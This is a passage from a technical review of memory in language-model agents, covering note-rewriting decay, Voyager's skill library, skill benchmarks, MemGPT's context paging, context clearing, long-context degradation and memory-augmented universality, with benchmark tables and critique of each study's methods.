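| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

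This is better evidence for written lessons than anything in the original Reflexion experiments, because the agent has neither retries nor an answer key. Lessons beat past trajectories by 4 to 7 points. Part of that gap may come from the choice of experiences, since Synapse emphasises successes. Flash with lessons did slightly better than Pro without them. The two models gained 8.3 and 7.2 points from lessons, so the benefit depended little on which model was used. Judging attempts and writing lessons require extra model calls.

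### Notes that get worse with rewriting

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that an agent that keeps refining its lessons often improves for a while and then gets worse. In WebShop, an agent succeeded 64% of the time with a memory built from 8 past examples, but 20% of the time with a memory built from 128, the same as with no memory.

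One test used 19 puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. It then wrote and repeatedly updated notes on the same puzzles, with access to the correct solutions. After ten rounds of updates, it solved only about 53% of the puzzles. When it wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19.

The starting figure of 100% makes the decline look somewhat larger than it is, because the team chose puzzles the model had already solved. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer estimate. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten passes. That 20-point loss is still large, given that the notes were based on correct solutions.

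Zhang and colleagues then restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when updating its notes, while keeping the puzzles and their order the same.

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the full solutions and writes no notes | 76.6% |

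Each rewrite can drop a detail or the condition under which a lesson applies, and the next rewrite starts from the damaged version. Models also merged lessons from unrelated puzzle types. In WebShop, one bad entry led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have bought the product, and deleting that entry raised the success rate. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length was not the cause.

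The decline also occurred in newer models. Zhang and colleagues used a general-purpose coding agent that gave four of these models full control over their notes, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete them.

| | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

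All four models' scores peaked and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their scores without memory, GLM 5.2 matched its score, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above. GPT-5.5 hardly gained anything even at its peak, perhaps because it could already solve most of the puzzles.

The success of full solutions seems to contradict ReasoningBank, where written lessons beat past trajectories. One difference is that ReasoningBank only adds lessons, which avoids the most damaging kind of update. The tasks probably matter too. The puzzles come from a few recurring families, so an old solution is nearly a template for a new one, while a record of a web session is long and full of irrelevant detail. Reflexion largely avoids damaging updates because it never edits its critiques and discards them all when the task ends.

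An agent that keeps its lessons for longer needs a way to find the bad ones. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that repeats a task with one retrieved lesson removed and checks whether the result changes. A lesson gains credit if the agent fails without it and loses credit if the agent succeeds only without it. The system uses these results to train a small model that predicts which lessons will help with a new task. Each lesson it checks requires an extra run.

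## Voyager: a library of reusable skills

With written lessons such as ExpeL's, the model still has to turn advice into actions. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stored the actions themselves as working programs. Its agent plays Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal in which players collect materials and craft them into tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond, so each advance depends on earlier ones.

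GPT-4 receives a text description of the character's surroundings and possessions, not an image of the screen. It then writes a short JavaScript program, which the scaffold runs in the game. The team measured effort in prompting iterations, each roughly one round of writing and running code.

### How a program becomes a skill

One of Voyager's three parts is the automatic curriculum, a GPT-4 prompt for choosing the next task, such as mining three iron ore. The prompt contains the character's state, lists of completed and failed tasks, and an instruction to propose tasks that are new but not too hard. It excludes building tasks because the text description isn't enough to confirm that a structure is right.

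The second part is a loop for revising code. After each run, GPT-4 receives messages from the game (for example, that a recipe needs seven more iron ingots) and any programming errors. A separate GPT-4 call, the self-verification step, checks the character's new state to decide whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the call writes a critique, much as in Reflexion. After four failed rounds, the task goes on the failed list and the curriculum proposes another.

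The skill library is the agent's main external memory. A program enters it and comes back out in four steps.

1. GPT-4 writes a function for the current task. The prompt asks it to make the function reusable and to check for any items it needs.
2. The scaffold runs the function. If self-verification passes, the function becomes a skill.
3. GPT-3.5 describes the skill in up to six sentences. The scaffold stores the code under an embedding of that description.
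4. For a later task, GPT-3.5 suggests in general terms how to do it. The scaffold combines the suggestion with feedback from the game, finds the five skills with the closest descriptions and adds their code to GPT-4's prompt.

In a test of 309 retrievals, the right skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time and came first 80.2% of the time.

New skills can call old ones. An example function in Voyager's prompt mines cobblestone. It first checks for a wooden pickaxe and, if there isn't one, calls `craftWoodenPickaxe`, an earlier skill. It then equips the pickaxe, explores until it finds stone and mines eight blocks. GPT-4 can write one line to get a pickaxe instead of working out the recipe again.

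A skill can run successfully once and still contain a bug. In the paper's code for crafting wooden planks, the skill looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if it finds none. But it then uses the result of the first, empty search, so the crafting step fails. The skill works only if the character already has a log, as it presumably did when the scaffold checked the skill. Another skill requires an iron pickaxe but doesn't check that the character has one.

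### Tools made with and without the library

Each agent had three runs of up to 160 iterations. The table shows the average number of iterations needed to reach each tool level.

| | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 | 94 ± 72 | 135 ± 103 | Never |
| Voyager without the library | 7 ± 2 | 9 ± 4 | 29 ± 11 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 7 | 102 (one run of three) |

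The paper's best-known result, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than earlier methods, comes from a comparison with AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals. AutoGPT took 92 iterations and Voyager took 6. AutoGPT lacks a curriculum and self-verification as well as a skill library. The library accounts for almost none of the speed-up, since Voyager without it was already 13 times faster than AutoGPT at wooden tools and reached stone tools slightly sooner than the full version.

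This isn't surprising, since the library is nearly empty at the start. The library should matter more later, and the results for iron and diamond weakly support that. The eight-iteration gap for iron is about as large as its standard error, if the ± figures are standard deviations. For diamond, only one of the six runs succeeded, and there was a 50% chance that it would be a run with the library even if the library had no effect.

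The number of items discovered is better evidence that the skill library helps over the long term. The full agent found 63 different items in 160 iterations, 3.3 times as many as the other methods. Without the library, the number of items found tended to level off in the later stages.

Removing the library also leaves much of the stored information in place, so the comparison measures what stored programs add to the rest. The curriculum still has its lists of completed and failed tasks, and the character keeps its tools and materials, even after dying. GPT-4 can still call functions that the researchers wrote for basic actions such as mining, crafting and fighting.

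### Moving the library to a new world

In a second experiment, the team emptied the character's inventory, created a new world and set four tasks the agent had not done before. The agent could not rely on its old world or tools, so this experiment isolates the library's effect much better. The team also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different scaffold. Each cell shows the number of successes in three attempts, with the average number of iterations for the successful ones in brackets. The limit was 50 iterations.

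| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoGPT with the library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| Voyager without the library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |

These four rows cover every combination of scaffold and library. The library adds four successes out of 12 to AutoGPT and one to Voyager. Voyager's scaffold adds 11 successes without the library and eight with it. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, the library accounts for 2.5 of the 12 successes and the scaffold for 9.5.

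Voyager could gain only one more success from the library, so the success counts understate the library's effect. Iteration counts aren't limited in this way, and they fall by 22% to 47%, depending on the task. On these tasks, then, the library mostly makes a capable agent faster. It also lets AutoGPT complete some tasks it otherwise couldn't, which shows that the stored code is useful outside the scaffold that produced it.

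The curriculum can't explain the scaffold's large share, because in this test GPT-4 split the task into subgoals for both agents. Self-verification is the most likely explanation. AutoGPT treats a subgoal as complete when its code runs without an error, so it can retrieve the right skill, fail to get the item and still move on to the next subgoal.

Every row in the table uses GPT-4, so the table doesn't show how much the model contributes to the results. It also leaves out the iterations needed to build the library. The stored skills save about 11 iterations per task. If building them took a full 160-iteration run, the agent would have to complete about 15 such tasks to save as many iterations as that run used.

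### The curriculum, the checks and the model

Wang and colleagues also changed other parts of the agent and counted the items it discovered. When they chose each task at random from 101 items, discoveries fell by 93%, to about four. This is a harsh comparison because a random order can require diamond equipment before the character has a wooden pickaxe. A fixed list of ten steps towards a diamond also did worse than the automatic curriculum, but such a list gives the agent little reason to look for other items.

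Removing self-verification cut discoveries by 73%. Part of that drop probably came from wasted effort. Without a check, the agent spent all four rounds on every task, even those it had finished in the first, so 160 iterations covered only 40 tasks.

The choice of model mattered about as much. With GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5, though GPT-4 ran the curriculum and the checks in both versions. GPT-3.5 also had to build its own library, so the swap changed both the model that wrote the skills and the model that used them. The team did not test GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's library.

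A newer model doesn't necessarily do better in this scaffold. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and changed the prompts as little as possible. The agent took 11, 19 and 25 iterations to make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, compared with 6, 11 and 21 for the original Voyager, and made the iron pickaxe in two of three runs. The difference is uncertain with so few runs, but it may be because the prompts were written for GPT-4.

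### Whether agents reuse what they store

A retrieved skill can help because the new program calls it, or because GPT-4 copies its style and its use of the game's commands. Voyager's experiments don't separate these effects. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) looked for actual reuse in two systems that build libraries for mathematics and found almost none.

The first system, LEGO-Prover, writes proofs that a computer can check and stores small proved results, called lemmas, for later use. It stored more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 appeared in the prompts for its successful proofs. Exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. The second system, TroVE, answers questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions. On 3,201 questions it kept 15 functions, and correct answers reused them three times in total. The reused functions test whether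 a number is prime or a perfect square.

The team then prevented reuse altogether. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when each problem had its own separate store, although this test covered just 12 problems. TroVE normally makes 15 attempts at a question, some of them using the library, and takes the most common answer. When none of the 15 attempts used the library, it scored higher in three of the four subjects tested. Repeated attempts and voting, rather than the stored functions, seem to explain most of its success.

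A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that had no library, using GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems. Given the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and the simpler method solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and its advantage disappeared when both methods had the same budget, with LEGO-Prover solving 23.8%.

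These findings probably don't fully apply to Voyager. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE have little in common beyond what standard Python packages already provide. Minecraft tasks overlap far more, since nearly every advanced item requires wood, stone and a furnace. Some of Voyager's stored skills also call others directly. For example, the skill for smelting iron calls one that makes a furnace, and the skill for catching fish calls one that makes a fishing rod. It is still unknown how much of the speed-up comes from such calls.

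### A ready-made library with smaller models

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li et al., 2024) gave a Minecraft agent a finished library of 40 basic and 183 composite skills. The composite skills handle their own prerequisites. For example, the skill for mining a diamond checks for an iron pickaxe and, if the agent lacks one, runs the skill that makes it, which checks for its own materials. The library's code obtained a diamond within ten minutes in 92.5% of 120 trials. The code already contains much of the planning that makes this a long task for Voyager.

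The agent ran on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a small model by current standards, which the researchers had trained further on questions about Minecraft. Without the library, the model mostly could not write code that ran, and the agent explored much less effectively. A good library can therefore make a small model useful at a task it could barely begin alone. But the researchers supplied the library's skills, so the result shows the value of good programs more than an agent's ability to accumulate them.

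The same paper contains a useful model swap, with the library fixed. Five models each made 40 attempts at farming and cooking tasks.

| Model using the library | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters, trained on Minecraft | 31 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, trained on Minecraft | 24 |
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 11 |
| Baichuan2, 7 billion parameters | 5 |

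None of these models had to write the library, yet their results range from 12.5% to 90%. Choosing and combining skills still takes a capable model, or at least one with knowledge of the game.

### Skills written by people and by models

Coding agents now use a looser form of skill, a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference files, which the agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 professional tasks, from flood analysis to financial filings. Human-curated skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold.

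The team also had models write their own skills. In one session, the team told the model to prepare skills for a task but not to solve it. In another, the model attempted the task with only those skills available.

| | No skills | Model-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

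The model-written skills lowered every score, by 8 to 12 points. (On an earlier version of the benchmark, the drop was only 1.3 points, the figure given in the survey *SoK* (2026).) The reasons are unclear. In 10 of 12 runs that the team examined with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skills, which explains why they didn't help but not why scores fell. In other runs, the skills presented errors as fact, or writing them took effort away from the task. The clearest success was a skill that was effectively an answer key for one task.

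Human-curated skills do improve performance, but the measured gain is probably too high. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The evaluation did not compare skills with irrelevant text of equal length. Some skills also supply a fact the task requires. In the flood task, success rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with a skill that named the standard statistical method and gave the code for it.

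Even so, the benchmark allows a rough comparison between the effect of skills and the effect of the model. Among the 15 models that ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands, scores without skills ranged from 16.0% to 51.5%, and adding skills raised scores by 15.7 points on average. The gain doesn't rise or fall steadily with ability. The weakest model gained 4.1 points, the mid-ranking GLM 5.1 gained 25.7, and Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest, gained 8.4. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes testing combinations of skills, models, scaffolds and memory from earlier work, but has no results so far.

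The models in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills before trying the task, whereas Voyager stores a program only after it has worked. Testing seems to make a large difference. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without skills and 90 with the first drafts of skills it wrote itself. When it could revise a failed skill up to five times, running the task again after each revision, it solved 143.

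Like Reflexion's HumanEval result, that comparison doesn't include an agent that simply retried. Another revision method with the same five rounds solved 124 tasks, so the quality of the revisions matters too. Rewriting skills without feedback can make them worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), two models each rewrote a set of skills for 30 rounds, and each model was then tested with both rewritten sets. All four combinations did worse than the original skills, by 6.0 points on average.

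With a suitable procedure, models can now produce skills as good as human-curated ones. In *Skill∞* (2026), agents scored 60.7% on SkillsBench tasks with automatically optimised skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with ordinary model-written skills. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) also reports that machine-made skills outperformed human-curated ones, by 1.5 points.

The agent also has to find the right skill, which is harder in a large collection. Voyager retrieved skills from a small library it had written itself. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and dropped again when the right ones were mixed with distractors from a collection of 34,000. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang and Fan, 2026) tested 31 public skills for web development and found that the ones that helped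 one model most were often not the ones that helped another, so a skill's record with one model isn't a reliable guide to its value for another.

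## MemGPT: moving text in and out of the context window

In Voyager, the scaffold searched the skill library and chose which programs to include in GPT-4's prompt. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model choose when to call functions that save, edit and search text outside its context window.

MemGPT was designed to get around small context windows. GPT-4 at its release could take in about 8,000 tokens, which the MemGPT paper estimates is roughly 140 chat messages. An assistant that talked to someone every day would soon lose the early conversations.

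### Virtual memory for a language model

MemGPT borrows its design from operating systems. Programs often need more fast memory than a computer has. The operating system therefore keeps the data in current use in fast memory, moves the rest to disk, and fetches pieces back when a program needs them. This is called paging. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and databases serve as the disk.

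The analogy does not extend to detecting missing data, and this difference matters for the results. A computer automatically detects when a program needs data that is on disk. MemGPT has no equivalent mechanism, so the model itself has to identify that it needs a message no longer in its context window and then produce a search that will find it.

The context window, which Packer and colleagues call the main context, has three parts:

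- The system instructions are fixed. They describe the stores and the functions for using them.
- The working context is a block of notes with a fixed size. It holds key facts about the user and about the character the agent is playing, and the model can change it only by calling a function.
- The message queue holds recent messages, function calls and their results. It starts with a running summary of everything the scaffold has removed.

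MemGPT has two stores outside the context window. Recall storage is a database where the scaffold automatically saves every message. Archival storage holds text of any length, such as notes the model saves or documents a developer loads.

When the prompt reaches a set share of the context window, for example 70%, the scaffold adds a "memory pressure" warning to the queue so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the scaffold evicts a block of messages, for example half a window's worth, and produces a new running summary from the old summary and the evicted messages. The evicted messages remain in recall storage, where the model can search for them.

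The scaffold checks each function call, runs it and returns the result or an error message. Long search results come in pages so that they don't overflow the context window. The model can set a flag to be called again as soon as the function finishes, which lets it run several searches before it replies.

### A question about lunch

The following trace uses a conversation from the *MemGPT* appendix in which the agent plays a keen surfer and the user wants to learn to surf. The model's notes and searches are invented, and the sizes assume GPT-4's 8,192-token window and 50 tokens per message.

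1. The two plan a trip to the beach at Pacifica. The agent mentions a Taco Bell there where they "could grab a bite after". The scaffold puts the message in the queue and saves a copy in recall storage.
2. At about 5,700 tokens, the scaffold adds its warning. The model writes "User is learning to surf, trip to Pacifica on Sunday" in the working context and leaves out the restaurant.
3. At 8,192 tokens, the scaffold evicts about 80 messages, including the one about Taco Bell. The new summary mentions the surfing trip but not the food.
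4. Hours later, the user asks what the place where they had lunch was called. The answer is nowhere in the window.
5. The model searches recall storage for "lunch" and sets the flag for another call. The search misses the message, which doesn't contain that word. The model tries "surfing" and finds it on the second page of results.
6. The scaffold adds that page to the end of the queue, and the model replies "Taco Bell".

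With MemGPT, a model can fail by answering without searching, choosing poor search terms, or stopping after the first page of results. If the whole conversation were in the context window, the model would only have to read it.

### Recalling old conversations

The deep memory retrieval test uses questions like the one about lunch. Each conversation has five sessions of about a dozen messages, written by people playing consistent characters. A language model wrote one question per conversation that nobody could answer from the character descriptions alone. Another model judged the answers.

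The comparison agents saw only a summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search every message.

| | Summary only | MemGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% | 28.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% | 60.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% | 58.1 points |

With only a summary, the three models are within 7 points of each other, and GPT-4 does worst. A better model can't recover a restaurant that the summary left out. With MemGPT, GPT-4 is 25.6 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. MemGPT thus improves GPT-4's score by 32 points more than it improves GPT-3.5 Turbo's. This interaction between memory and model is larger than GPT-3.5 Turbo's whole gain from memory. GPT-4 with MemGPT scores 53.8 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo with a summary. Averaged over the two orders in which the memory and the model can be changed, MemGPT accounts for 44.3 of those points and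 the better model for 9.5.

The prompts also favoured MemGPT somewhat. They told the comparison agents to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked the information, but told MemGPT to make its best guess. The judge was told to be generous and would accept a list of several souvenirs if it included the right one.

In a second conversation test, the agent opened a new session with a message that drew on what it knew about the user. Packer and colleagues measured how closely each opener matched the known facts. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.830 and GPT-4 scored 0.868, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people. The facts for this task came mainly from the working context, which the model can see without searching. That may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, scored nearly as well as GPT-4, though the test did not include a version without memory for comparison.

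### Searching documents and following keys

To test document question-answering, Packer and colleagues put Wikipedia passages in archival storage and asked 50 factual questions. The comparison agents received the top-ranked passages from a single search, up to the test's limit. MemGPT used the same search method but could ask for more pages or search again. Every answer had to include a supporting passage, so a model could not rely on what it had learned in training.

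The passage with the answer often ranked below the first dozen search results. GPT-4 without MemGPT therefore improved as it received more passages, until they no longer fitted in its context window and the team had to shorten them. MemGPT's accuracy did not depend on the number of passages, and was about the same with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It was much lower with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Packer and colleagues attribute this to that model's limited ability to call functions. Even the stronger models often stopped searching before they reached the right page of results. The agent had not written any of this text, so the test measures repeated searching more than memory of past work.

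The nested key-value test has even less to do with memory. The agent gets 140 key-value pairs made of long random codes and has to find the value for a given key. That value may itself be a key that the agent has to look up, with up to four additional lookups in all. The table shows how each model performed as the number of additional lookups increased.

| | Without MemGPT | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
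| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% at one step | Starts to decline at two steps |
| GPT-4 | 0% by three steps | No decline up to four steps |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0% by three steps | Starts to decline at two steps |

MemGPT's advantage here comes from splitting one hard question into a series of easy lookups, with a model call for each. It can't come from keeping information that the comparison agents had lost, because all 140 pairs take up about 8,000 tokens and those agents had them in their context windows. Current reasoning models could probably follow such a chain of lookups without an external store.

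This test also shows that skill with the functions differs from general ability. GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4 when neither used MemGPT, but worse when both did, because it stopped making lookups too early. It did so although the prompt included an instruction, in capital letters, not to stop until it had checked that the value was not another key.

No experiment completely isolated function calling, so some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's shortfall could be due to poor reading. One way to test this would be to give it the messages that GPT-4 had found and see whether it could then answer.

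### What the full conversation does to the result

In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) ran the full-history baseline that the deep memory retrieval test lacked. Their employer sells a memory service, also called Zep, that extracts dated facts from conversations and links them in a graph. The results for the running summary and MemGPT come from Packer and colleagues' paper.

| What the model receives | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
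|---|---|---|
| Running summary | 35.3% | – |
| Summaries of the sessions | 78.6% | 88.0% |
| MemGPT's search results | 93.4% | – |
| Whole conversation | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| Zep's search results | 94.8% | 98.2% |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo the whole conversation works as well as MemGPT. The two scores differ by one point, or five questions out of 500, and the two teams used different releases of the model. Better summaries alone recover 43 of the 58 points that MemGPT gained over a running summary, so most of that gain reflects how little the running summary preserved.

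Packer and colleagues could have run this baseline with the models they tested, although longer context windows now make it a more obvious choice. Each conversation has at most 60 messages, and they estimated that the three models' windows could hold 140, 300 and 2,600 messages. They used the summary to imitate a conversation too long for the window, which is a reasonable way to demonstrate the mechanism but doesn't show that MemGPT beats a model that reads the whole conversation when it fits.

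Rasmussen and colleagues criticise the questions as well. Some refer to a "weird hobby" or a "favorite drink to relax with" when nobody in the conversation had described anything that way. The researchers therefore turned to LongMemEval, a harder test whose conversations average 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o answered 60.2% of the questions correctly with the whole conversation in its context window and 71.2% with Zep, which supplied about 1,600 tokens.

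So an external store can help even when the full record fits in the context window. But the test had no plain-retrieval baseline, and an ordinary search of the messages might have done as well. The gain was also uneven, with accuracy falling from 94.6% to 80.4% on questions about something the assistant had said. The team could not test MemGPT itself, because it had no way to load an existing conversation and their workaround failed. Its design was tested in later comparisons, such as those of its successor, Letta, on linked tasks.

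### Clearing the window and remembering

Zep's score could have risen because it retrieved the right facts or because it kept more than 113,000 tokens of other text out of GPT-4o's prompt. MemGPT also combines these two effects, since it shortens the prompt by evicting text and keeps the evicted text available in its stores.

Anthropic offers context clearing and memory as separate features. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing starts when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens by default. The system replaces the oldest tool results, such as web pages and file contents, with a short placeholder and keeps the three most recent. The model can still see which tools it called. If the developer also turns on the memory tool, the model first gets a warning to save important information in its files, much like MemGPT's memory-pressure warning. Coding agents can use both features to drop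 old test results while keeping project notes.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in September 2025, gives results for an internal set of multi-step search tasks. Clearing old tool results improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. Adding memory therefore improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone (from 129 to 139, with the baseline set at 100).

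By this measure, clearing accounts for about three quarters of the combined gain. Memory's share might be larger if it were added first, but Anthropic reports no result for the memory tool without clearing. Anthropic also doesn't give the underlying scores or the number of tasks, so it's hard to tell how reliable the 8% is.

Search tasks probably understate how much memory can help, because an agent can usually reopen a web page that was cleared from its context window. Memory should help more in conversations, where a cleared remark has no other copy.

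Some of the 29% may also have come from tasks that the baseline could not finish. In a separate test with 100 rounds of web search, clearing let agents complete work that would otherwise have failed when the window filled up, and it cut token use by 84%. Completing such tasks isn't evidence that the model works better with less text.

In a tutorial, Anthropic also distinguishes clearing from compaction, which replaces the whole history with a summary. It recommends clearing for bulky results that the agent can fetch again, compaction for long conversations, and memory for knowledge that has to last between sessions. It warns that compaction is less suitable for tasks that need exact details from early in the conversation. GPT-4's score of 32% with a summary in the deep memory retrieval test is an extreme example.

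### How far long contexts still hurt

Models have become much better at finding a single fact in a long text. In 2025, Chroma, which makes a retrieval database, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks such as copying repeated words. By October 2026, leading models scored nearly perfectly on recall tests with 512,000 tokens, according to *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026).

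The same models did far worse when the answer was not written anywhere in the text. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on state tracking, such as working out where some balls are after a long series of cup swaps, and on pattern learning, such as predicting a chess player's next move from earlier games. Some models' scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better than naive guesses on three of the state-tracking tasks.

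A longer list of swaps is also a harder problem, so the state-tracking results mix the effects of length and difficulty. Pattern learning gives cleaner evidence about length because more examples should make prediction easier. Even so, scores often rose a little and then fell as the number of examples grew. Giving the models more tokens for reasoning helped only up to a point.

The cup task suits external memory particularly well. Yen and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can usually solve it, because the list of positions stays the same size however many swaps there are. The models had to work from the full list of swaps in one call and were instructed not to use code. An agent that updated a file after every swap would face a series of very easy steps.

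Length may not be the main cause of the decline. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested whether five small open models could find the value that belonged to a key. Surrounding the answer with neutral text, up to 32,000 tokens in total, did not reduce accuracy. But adding a single statement that gave the same key a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer less probability. Task difficulty also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often did well on the basic tasks with 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

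Even so, some current models lose accuracy on much shorter inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and all three got worse as the text grew. On one set of tasks, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% at around 20,000. All three models made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

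If competing statements cause many of a model's errors, long agent histories are a particular problem because they are full of old file versions and abandoned plans. MemGPT's working context has an advantage over a raw transcript because the model can overwrite a fact when it changes, while the transcript keeps both versions.

Results from agents are harder to interpret. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of earlier work, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed in a longer history. The necessary information was still in the window, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. This suggests that better retrieval alone would not have prevented the failures.

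*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of context length from those of the number of steps an agent had taken. Limiting the context made performance worse, so the paper attributes the decline to the number of steps. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 29% gain from clearing, but the two may have removed different things. Old search results are easy to replace, but a limit that also cuts instructions or earlier decisions can remove information the agent still needs.

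## A million-step task with its state held outside the model

MemGPT's model had to decide what to save and when to search for it. In a simpler arrangement, each call gives the model a short record of where the task stands, and the model returns one step and an updated record. In theory, this is enough to run any program. In 2025, a research team used it to complete a task of more than a million steps without error.

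### What a memory adds in theory

A model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, a huge table listing the output for each input could in principle replace it. Computer scientists call such a machine a finite automaton. It can't, for example, check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because there is no limit to how many open brackets it might have to count.

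*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that adding an external memory removes this limit. In the proof, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, simulates a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. The version in the proof has 15 states and two symbols. If it reads a 0 in state A, for instance, it leaves the 0 in place, moves right and switches to state B.

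The memory holds the tape, the position of the head and one prompt for each state. The agent then repeats a short cycle:

1. The scaffold fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head.
2. The model outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. The scaffold extracts these values by simple text matching and updates the memory.

Only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all of them with the model's randomness turned off, and every answer was correct, so the simulation stays correct however long it runs. The text matching is only a finite automaton, so the extra computational power has to come from the memory.

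An external store is thus necessary for some tasks whose working state can grow without limit, however good the model is. But the proof doesn't show whether a model will choose good steps. Schuurmans wrote the prompts, and the model only had to apply one if-then rule at a time, which a 29-line table could do. Even this took careful prompting. Some other models failed, and no wording got reliable answers to if-then-else rules.

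In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory and the text matching. Their system appends each output of Gemini 1.5 Pro to a growing text, which the model reads through a small window that moves forward one symbol at a time. The model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

The growing text still acts as a store outside the context window, but the model can only read it in order, which makes the system extremely slow. Moving the simulated head one place to the right in a text of 100 symbols takes about 980,000 calls. Sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one, and without rules like these, which let the text grow, the system can't run every program.

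Practical tasks rarely come near this theoretical limit. The state of the million-step task below is 20 numbers in three lists, which fits easily in any context window. The practical reason for storing it outside the model is to limit errors.

### How errors limit the length of a task

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting this equal to one half and solving for H gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

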